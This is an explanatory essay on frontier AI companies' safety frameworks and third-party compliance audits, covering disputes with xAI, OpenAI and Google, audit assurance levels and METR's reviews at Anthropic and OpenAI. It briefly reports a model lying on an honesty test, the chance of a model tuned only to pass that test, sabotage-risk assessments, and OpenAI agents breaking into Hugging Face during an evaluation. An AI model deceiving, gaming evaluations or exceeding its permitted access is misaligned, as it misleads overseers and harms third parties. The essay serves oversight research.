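The dispute over xAI is the easiest to judge because the company had published a numerical limit. Its August 2025 framework barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models often do. The record most likely to help xAI would be a note, written before it published the framework, showing that it meant to exempt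 coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, but the score alone doesn't show whether xAI made the model more honest or merely tuned it to pass the test.

OpenAI's dispute was over wording. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as High capability in cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework requires such a model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before it is deployed. The framework treats safeguards against malicious users separately from those against a misaligned model, meaning one that might cause harm on its own. Gallagher argues that the classification should have triggered the safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

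OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant these safeguards to apply only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework, which lists a lack of autonomous capability as one possible argument that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. But without a robust test for this capability, OpenAI is poorly placed to argue that its model lacks it.

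Two internal records could settle most of this dispute. The framework calls for a Safeguards Report, which matches each way severe harm could occur with the safeguards against it. OpenAI also promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. OpenAI could fairly blame its own drafting if the group wrote down the narrower reading before anyone knew whether the safeguards would be ready, but that reading would look more like an excuse if it first appeared a few days before the launch. The records should also show whether the group recommended the release or the chief executive overruled it. OpenAI's employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, but outsiders have no such right.

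On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had also run further safety evaluations, and that these supported the decision to launch.

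Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the Deep Think update, and Google published a separate model card for it, a document describing a model and its tests. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The higher score doesn't prove this, because a model can also do better on such tests when given more time to reason. But Google's commitment covers any material increase in performance, whatever the cause, and a score that more than doubled seems to qualify.

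Google could settle the matter with its release log and the dated results of the additional evaluations. The log should identify which version of the model answered users from 12 February. If Google tested that version before the launch, it kept its promise to evaluate the model, and the complaint would be about misleading answers and unpublished results. If it tested only the older model, it probably violated its framework.

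A company can also avoid a breach by promising less. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, the level above High. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework after finding that its Astra model might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level, and still linked to the 2025 framework. OpenAI had only "expected" to finish the update first, so it can reasonably deny having broken a commitment.

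Such complaints are even harder to make under the legal frameworks. OpenAI's requires "appropriate" safety mitigations but does not explicitly require safeguards against misalignment when cyber capability is high. Gallagher says Anthropic's defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them. She expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant because, in her view, the company designed the framework to be easy to pass. When Illinois's audits begin in 2028, auditors will not be required to check the more detailed promises that led to these disputes unless a company includes its voluntary policy in the framework it publishes under the law.

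## How does a third-party review of a company's safety process work?

The disputes over xAI, OpenAI and Google depended on records that only the companies hold, such as release logs and notes of safety decisions. A third-party compliance review would let an outsider read them. When Homewood and colleagues wrote about such reviews in May 2025, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had promised to commission them, but there seemed to be no practical guidance for carrying them out. Their paper covers the decisions a company has to make, from hiring the reviewer to responding to the findings.

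A review begins with a contract that sets its scope, what the reviewer may see and who receives the report. Companies generally negotiate these terms in private. Brundage and colleagues would prefer standard terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want auditors to be able to widen an enquiry when they find something unexpected. Under a narrow contract, a reviewer can miss important evidence. In the story of the nine-day launch, a reviewer hired to examine "the weapons evaluation" might never see the emails about who received the scores.

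### Choosing a reviewer

No single kind of firm has all the skills for this work. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience with compliance reviews and confidential material, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but, when Homewood and colleagues wrote, had never conducted a compliance review. Law firms are good at interviewing staff, and legal privilege can protect what they find. Privilege might make a company more candid with them, but it could also help the company keep a bad finding secret. Homewood and colleagues also consider consultants, security auditors and specialist AI auditors, who mostly examine companies that use AI models rather than build them.

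They prefer a team led by an accounting firm, with an evaluation organisation as its subcontractor. Reviewing the nine-day launch would take both. An accountant might notice that the risk officer's approval predated the second test run, while an evaluator would know why a run with better tools reveals more about the model.

Reviewers without conflicts of interest are hard to find. Homewood and colleagues advise companies to choose a reviewer that does not also sell them consulting or model evaluations, but the organisations that understand frontier models best often already test them for the same companies. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company under audit, but would let other team members own them if they disclosed it. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's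 independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. There are so few frontier AI companies that a specialist auditor would struggle to keep each client's share of its fees below those thresholds.

The company normally chooses and pays its reviewer, as it will under Illinois's law. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published in September 2026, safety claims about AI systems still rested entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they had selected.

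Even the campaign for independent audits has some ties to the industry. Miles Brundage founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes these audits, and The Decoder reports that its first $7.5 million included donations from employees of leading AI companies. He described these donors as people who wanted more accountability, which is plausible. In any case, AVERI does not plan to become a large-scale auditor. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it a think tank that hopes to run some pilot audits.

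### What the reviewer may see

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, including internal reports and approval emails, show how it carries out those intentions. Operational sources, which are staff interviews, message threads and meetings the reviewer attends, give a closer view of daily work. Technical sources include test results, system logs and the models themselves.

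In the nine-day launch, the structural sources would probably look fine, because the organization chart includes a chief risk officer and the board minutes record that the model passed. The approval email would show that she signed after receiving one score. The reviewer would learn about the second score only from the test team's results or a frank conversation with the evaluation lead.

Giving reviewers more access raises the risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an insider from Amazon Web Services who noticed a faulty setting during a security review and later used it to access customer data at the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, logging which files they open and making them read sensitive documents on site. Reviewers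 have little need for model weights when they examine who makes safety decisions, so a company can withhold its most dangerous secrets without weakening the review much.

### Judging compliance

Suppose the framework requires the risk officer to review "relevant evaluation results". The third-party reviewer could grade the company against that requirement as written. This takes little work and is easy for outsiders to follow, but the reviewer would have to decide whether the higher score was relevant, and the company could argue that it was not.

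The alternative is a control framework, which breaks each promise into specific controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For example, a control might require the test team to send the risk officer every completed run within two working days. The reviewer would then test a random selection of controls and note any deviations. This is routine in finance. But the company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls before the review, so it can turn a vague promise into one that is easy to keep. A good reviewer would check whether the controls cover the promise before checking whether staff follow them.

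Homewood and colleagues also discuss maturity scales, which rate a process from "reactive" to "optimized". They think these scales probably go beyond a compliance review, which only has to determine whether the company passes.

### After the fieldwork

The company should have a chance to correct factual errors before the auditor finalises the report. Brundage and colleagues want any objections from the company recorded, along with the auditor's response. The report should state its scope, what the auditor could not examine and why, how confident the auditor is, and the reasons for each conclusion. The board and senior executives should receive the full report.

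The public may receive much less. A company can publish nothing, announce that a review took place, release a summary, or release a detailed report with its plans for fixing problems. The reviewer should preferably write any summary, since readers may suspect that one written by management leaves out the bad parts.

When the reviewer finds non-compliance, the company can carry on as before or delay certain actions, such as a launch, until it has fixed the most important problems or all of them. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company decide in advance which areas are important enough to justify a delay. If the company in the nine-day launch had listed sending test results to the risk officer as one of these areas, the missing score would delay its next model. A delay gives managers a strong reason to fix the problem, but it also encourages them to accept a hasty fix.

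A company that schedules reviews whenever it likes can wait until its records look good. Annual reviews prevent that, but staff may behave unusually well when one is due. A review before each major release would encourage that good behaviour when a release is being prepared, although companies would resist the delay. Audits can also go out of date. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose examining governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and automatically monitoring the fastest-changing parts of a system.

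Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Test of compliance | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
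| Disclosure | Public statement that a review took place | Result published, summary sent privately to customers, industry bodies and governments | Summary published, detailed results sent privately to the same groups |
| Response to non-compliance | No delay | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until a wider set of key areas complies |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

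They think that leading companies could manage either of the first two packages for a first review. Outsiders would gain very little from the minimalist package. An accounting firm would read charts and minutes and grade vague promises, and the company would then announce that a review had happened. The firm would probably miss the problem in the nine-day launch. Companies can mix the packages, but some combinations waste money. For example, a company would gain little by hiring specialists in model evaluation and showing them only an organisation chart.

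### Benefits and costs

Homewood and colleagues expect the main benefit of a review to be that companies follow their own frameworks more closely. They cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, but that research comes from ordinary workplaces and doesn't show that a review has made an AI company safer. They also expect reviews to keep directors and other staff better informed. If rivals could see from published results that a company was keeping its promises, they might feel less pressure to rush out their own models.

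Reviews also have drawbacks, including fees, demands on safety staff and lawyers, and the risk of leaks. Some of these burdens are the same whatever the company's size, so they are harder on small developers. A review could also wrongly fail a company and damage its reputation, or wrongly pass it and reassure people who ought to worry. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

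I think self-censorship is the most serious problem for a review of internal independence, because the best witnesses are employees. They may fear retaliation, believe that speaking up will change nothing, or stand to lose money if a launch is delayed. Lawyers may also worry about creating a record that the company knew of a danger and did nothing, which a court could treat as evidence of negligence. Private interviews and anonymous surveys help, although people may still be able to guess who said what in a team of six.

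### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers know how much to rely on an audit. Their proposed audits are broader than Homewood and colleagues' reviews. Auditors would check a company's claims and its compliance with its own policies, and also compare its practices with regulations and industry best practice. The level expresses how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, even if the conclusion is that the company's safeguards are terrible.

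| Level | Time | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, an organisation chart, signed statements, interviews with key staff | Glaring gaps between policies and documents, and dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
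| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the internals of key systems, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across departments | Sloppiness, selective use of good results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere in the company, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, any decision or process, continuous access to relevant safety communications | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
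| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections by separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels differ largely in how far an auditor can generalise their findings. For instance, an AAL-1 audit of one of OpenAI's released products would not have covered the internal evaluation from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At AAL-2, auditors look at more than one system and check that the model they tested is the one customers are using. At AAL-3, auditors can examine the whole company by default.

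Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, perhaps those that in the past year have built a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible in 2027 with enough investment.

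For internal governance, the gap between AAL-1 and AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. An AAL-2 auditor reads release checklists and records of objections, and so can compare what managers did with what the policy required. An audit at the recommended minimum level would largely leave open whether a risk officer is independent.

### The industry's categories

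The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) groups outside assessments by three functions, based on practices that the Forum's members use or have considered. The Forum is an industry body of AI companies, so its report is good evidence of what developers find acceptable but weaker evidence of what the public needs.

In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own assessment. The assessor might rerun a test, examine whether it measures the right thing, or follow the reasoning from the results to the decision to release the model. In a robustness assessment, the assessor uses its own methods, including attempts to break the model's safeguards. In supplementation, the assessor provides expertise or extra staff for the company's internal assessments.

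In the nine-day launch, confirmation might involve repeating the weapons test, which the Forum considers especially helpful when a result is close to a threshold. An outside team testing for robustness would design a different test. A biologist brought in for supplementation would help the evaluation lead improve her own test, but would not give an independent opinion on the result. A press release could describe all three as "third-party assessment", making this distinction easy to miss.

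None of these functions includes asking whether the risk officer saw both scores, although an assessor who followed the reasoning behind the release might find out by chance. The Forum states that its report does not cover broader AI auditing or assessments of regulatory compliance, and that outside assessments complement internal governance without replacing it. This position is reasonable, but it does not address who checks the internal governance.

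### Using the internal auditors' evidence

A reviewer who comes once a year has to reconstruct months of decisions. An internal audit unit could make this much easier because it works inside the company all year. Gomez and colleagues describe three kinds of audit the unit could perform, which would examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and governance (who makes decisions and with what information). Governance audits are the cheapest and least disruptive, and their findings stay valid longest because reporting lines change less often than models do.

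The unit can be in-house, outsourced or a mix of both. The British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced unit in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024. Gomez and colleagues think AI companies would get the most flexibility from an internal head of audit who can call in outside specialists. General auditors would read governance, personnel and finance records, while a smaller technical group would examine model weights and dangerous test results in a secure room. If something went wrong between scheduled audits, the unit could complete a narrower review in six to eight weeks.

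Two of the suggested tests would be particularly useful to an outside reviewer. In one, internal auditors would search unredacted board and committee minutes for any deployment that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent. In the other, they would look for documented cases in which the safety framework had stopped or substantially changed a decision. The reviewer could start with the results and with the auditors' notes on whether managers had fixed earlier problems.

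An outside reviewer risks simply repeating what the internal auditors found. Suppose the auditors asked the head of product whether the risk officer receives all test results, and reported that he does. If the outside firm reads their report and agrees, the public gets two reports that rest on the same unchecked answer. Something similar can happen without an audit unit. Gomez and colleagues note that METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions, and that METR did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them.

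Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own. An outside reviewer can still use their work if the reviewer redoes some of it from the original records, including cases the internal auditors passed. The reviewer should choose those cases, and the report should identify any conclusion that relies on internal audit work the reviewer did not check. This problem may not arise yet at Anthropic and OpenAI, since neither company's published framework mentions an internal audit unit.

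### A worked example: is the risk officer independent?

Suppose the company behind the nine-day launch claims that its chief risk officer is independent of product development, as the EU Code's rule on separate duties would suggest. The reviewer first has to define independence in practice. A workable definition is that nobody responsible for products can control her pay, her job or the information she receives, and that someone with the authority to stop a launch answers her objections. The reviewer should write down what would count as failure before opening any files, because problems are easy to excuse afterwards.

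The reviewer asks for the organisation chart, the safety officer's job description, the document that gives her authority, and a signed statement from management. The claim that she is independent fails if she reports to the head of product or also runs a research team. If she reports to the chief executive and has no product duties, the reviewer can conclude only that the company has designed the post to be separate. These documents would not show that she had received one score instead of two.

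**Interviews and pay terms.** The reviewer talks privately to the risk officer, the evaluation lead, the head of product and a few more junior staff, and asks each who can stop a launch. If the risk officer believes she can but the product managers have never heard of this power, something is wrong. The reviewer also reads the risk officer's contract, bonus formula and last performance review. A bonus that depends on launching on time or a performance review written by the head of product would count as a failure.

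A risk officer's shares in the company are harder to judge. Senior staff at AI companies commonly own shares, and a successful launch can make them richer. A reviewer who failed every officer with shares would probably fail nearly all of them in the industry. It seems more sensible to fail officers whose pay depends on a particular product or launch date, and to report ordinary shares as a limit on an officer's independence.

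The reviewer next needs to examine release decisions to see what happened when the risk officer disagreed with someone. The list of releases should come from the system that deploys models, because the risk officer's files would omit any launch that nobody told her about. Suppose there were 40 releases last year, counting updates and internal models, and the reviewer picks 12 at random. For each one, the reviewer collects the dated test results, the messages sent to the risk officer, her reply, the final decision and the reasons for it.

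She objected to four of the 12. The company postponed one launch by three weeks for more testing and added a safeguard before another. In the third case, the chief executive overruled her, wrote down why and told the board. All three outcomes are compatible with independence, since an independent adviser can be wrong or lose an argument. The company released the fourth model before answering her question about a weapons test, which is the sort of failure that Gomez and colleagues' search of the minutes should find.

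The nine-day launch is one of the eight releases she did not object to. The test team's folder contains two scores, but the message to her contains only the lower one. This is also a failure, and arguably a worse one, because she never had the chance to object. A reviewer who looked only at her objections would have missed it.

If she had objected to nothing all year, the log alone would prove little, so the reviewer should look for releases with borderline results and ask her why she didn't object to them. If she had no convincing answer, the evidence would be inconclusive.

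If someone had withheld a result in four of the 40 releases, a random sample of 12 would miss all four about 22% of the time. The reviewer should therefore also include every launch with a test score close to a threshold. A company should not benefit from refusing, without good reason, to hand over the records. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw the unfavourable conclusion when this happens.

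The evidence described so far corresponds roughly to AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-3, the reviewer would follow major decisions as people made them and could read the relevant messages at any time. The reviewer might then learn that the risk officer had drafted an objection and withdrawn it after a call from the chief executive, or that managers had stopped inviting her to launch meetings. Either could count as a failure if the reasons were commercial. A favourable opinion would also lapse when the company made an important change, such as moving safety staff under the head of research, and the reviewer would have to start again.

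Homewood and colleagues warn that staff under constant observation may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace, and an auditor who spends years with the same managers may grow fond of them. I doubt AAL-4's hardware checks would add much for this claim, since a company can ignore its risk officer without running a hidden data centre. Unannounced interviews with the officer's staff would probably be more useful.

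## What have reviews with inside access found?

Much of the public's inside information about AI companies' safety processes comes from METR, which has reviewed risk assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI since 2025. It has found a conclusion that the evidence did not adequately support and a public statement that sounded more certain than the private version. Anthropic has rewritten documents during these reviews. But METR has mostly examined whether claims about models are sound, and none of the reviews described here tested whether a company's safety staff could stop a release.

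### The compliance reviews Anthropic promised

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), Anthropic committed to having a third party check about once a year whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. It expected to revise the list of procedures because nobody had reviewed such a policy before. The commitment probably dates from the October 2024 rewrite, since the change log lists no later amendment to it. If so, the first review was due around October 2025.

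Anthropic doesn't seem to have published either one. The entries in its public list of policy updates up to 26 May 2026 don't mention a completed third-party compliance review. Anthropic found the shortfalls it disclosed in 2024, such as the late evaluations, in its own review. AIWI says that Anthropic informally shared figures on the use of its whistleblowing system during a review of the scaling policy with METR. That may have been a compliance review, or AIWI may mean one of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic promised only to commission the reviews, so it could have kept its promise without publishing them. But outsiders can't tell whether it did, which defeats much of the purpose of a third-party check.

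Anthropic has also loosened its promise to tell the public about breaches. Under version 2.2 of its policy, it would periodically release information on internal reports of possible non-compliance. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, it updates the board every quarter and "may provide public notice" when a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. The policy still includes a yearly third-party review.

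*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 policy, objected that the procedure for the most important decisions was little more than approval by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. It suggested strong third-party auditing as a more ambitious approach. A yearly procedural review would not have met that objection, because a reviewer could confirm that both officials had approved a decision without examining whether anyone could have made them reconsider.

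A compliance review also can't hold a company to a promise it has withdrawn. Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to pause training any model at least as capable as one that needed stronger security than the company had in place. A reviewer in January 2026 could have asked whether the company was ready to do that. On 24 February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so a reviewer after that date could check only whether the board had approved the change and consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A footnote in version 2.2 had already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

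One reason Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that it could not determine from its tests how risky its models were. The models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This uncertainty would trouble any reviewer, because a rule that makes a company pause at a threshold is hard to audit when nobody can agree on whether a model has reached it.

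In its current policy, Anthropic makes conditional promises instead. If it has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model able to automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures or delay. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. A compliance reviewer would therefore have to judge what Anthropic reasonably believed about its rivals, which is much harder than checking whether a training run stopped.

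### Outside review of risk reports

The February rewrite also introduced a new kind of outside review. Reviewers receive a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report, with few or no redactions, and publish their opinion of its evidence and reasoning, and of the redactions made in the public version. This is closer to an adequacy review than a compliance review. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

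The policy makes such a review compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out so much that readers can't judge the overall risk. GovAI describes the threshold as a very high bar. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that the redactions go too far. Employees who read the unredacted report can also object, but in July 2026 Anthropic reduced that group from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. The Trust's power to request a review, which it gained in April, is therefore an important safeguard.

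The timing limits what reviewers can influence. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, but the board normally gets it after the chief executive and the officer have made their decision. Under version 2.2, those two had to tell the board and the Trust about a decision to deploy before going ahead. Anthropic hopes that the outside review will eventually finish before the board starts its own. For now, a reviewer of the nine-day launch would probably comment on a model that customers were already using.

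### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic tried out the process before its policy required it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and similar models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. Two Anthropic colleagues reviewed the report, as did METR, an outside organization.

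For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material. METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations and agreed with Anthropic's assessment. But as Gomez and colleagues observed, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to its questions. Its agreement is therefore better evidence that the argument was sound than that the underlying facts were right. Anthropic published both reviews alongside its report.

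Anthropic had found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could automate an entry-level researcher's work, and its assessments had become more subjective than it liked. It therefore promised a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model covered by this promise, and Anthropic published its report in February 2026, after releasing the model.

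METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) draws on an unredacted copy of the report and other internal material. METR first reviewed the version of 11 February. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, while METR was still examining the report, and METR thought the revision generally represented the evidence clearly but could use more analysis in places. METR (2026) published both reviews on 12 March, with an account of how they differed, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March draft. Anthropic had already decided to release the model before it revised the report, and METR was reviewing the argument for that decision.

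METR was more critical of the next document, Anthropic's February Risk Report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the report on automated research, which relied heavily on the survey of 16 staff, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR updated its review to account for them. METR said it would publish another review if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion. This is probably the clearest case of an outside review changing what an AI company publishes about risk.

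Readers still had to take a lot on trust. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and the staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out.

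### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company's safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's.

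*应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encouraged employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on risk. Anthropic pays METR no fee and can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information. METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Its funding comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as Britain's AI institute.

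METR's main project at Anthropic was to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. A project of this length would fit even the lowest AI Assurance Level, though METR saw more internal data than that level requires.

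METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure of this figure.

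According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. The report also includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

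Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since the project was about how to build AI faster. It would be a much weaker reason for redacting a review of who approves launches, because a competitor would gain little from learning, for example, that a risk officer had received one test score instead of two.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and finds the private one less certain about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly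 two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

That small difference matters because, under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if the company observes or expects the pace of AI progress to double and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold", which appears to be this one.

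If Anthropic had concluded that they had, it would have had to arrange an outside review of the whole report, provided the redactions were significant. Its conditional promises to delay development might also have applied, depending on its competitors. Anthropic's own judgement about a borderline number therefore determined whether an outside review was required. METR could point out the discrepancy between the public and private reports because it had read both.

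Anthropic had also revised the definition of this threshold on 8 July, a week before the date to which METR's conclusion applies. The revision clarified that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic said the threshold had been hard to define and the change reflected issues that had come up in discussion. There is no public evidence that Anthropic made the change to avoid crossing the threshold, but a compliance reviewer would want to see when the discussion began and what staff believed at that time about the pace of progress.

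### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if its staff had to be as independent as the law requires financial auditors to be.

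Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports are narrower. They exclude people who have a financial interest in the company and people who are related to, romantically involved with, or living with someone who works there, but they don't exclude friends. The policy also warns against choosing reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it needs companies to give it access, which could make it reluctant to offend them.

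METR's published criticism suggests that these social ties have not led it to approve whatever Anthropic submits. In May it found Anthropic's case inadequately supported, and in November it questioned whether the company had already crossed its own threshold. METR might have been harsher without the ties, but outsiders can't test that while so much of the evidence is secret.

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors represent a government, while METR is there by invitation. When METR disagrees, it can do little more than publish, and it can't require Anthropic to hold back a model. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would have no legal right to stay.

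### METR's work at OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone could download. Because it could not recall the models after release, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could retrain the larger one to reach High capability in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. It asked METR to review the methods and results.

OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and were feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain (METR, 2025). The evaluation lead in the nine-day launch wanted three more weeks of testing, or 15 business days, so her request would have exceeded the limit by one day.

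METR made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. The group then reviewed the testing and, according to OpenAI's model card, concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability.

This review had one advantage over those at Anthropic in 2026, because its advice reached people with a formal role in the decision, and the deadline implies that OpenAI wanted advice it could use before deciding. But METR reviewed the test, not the Safety Advisory Group, so its work doesn't show whether the group could have stopped the release if the retrained model had scored higher.

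IT之家 reports that METR was one of several organisations investigating the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and that its staff read thousands of logs on laptops that OpenAI supplied. Logs made at the time are better evidence than answers that managers write afterwards. But investigators still depend on the company for a complete set, and a company that supplies the laptops may be able to see which files they open.

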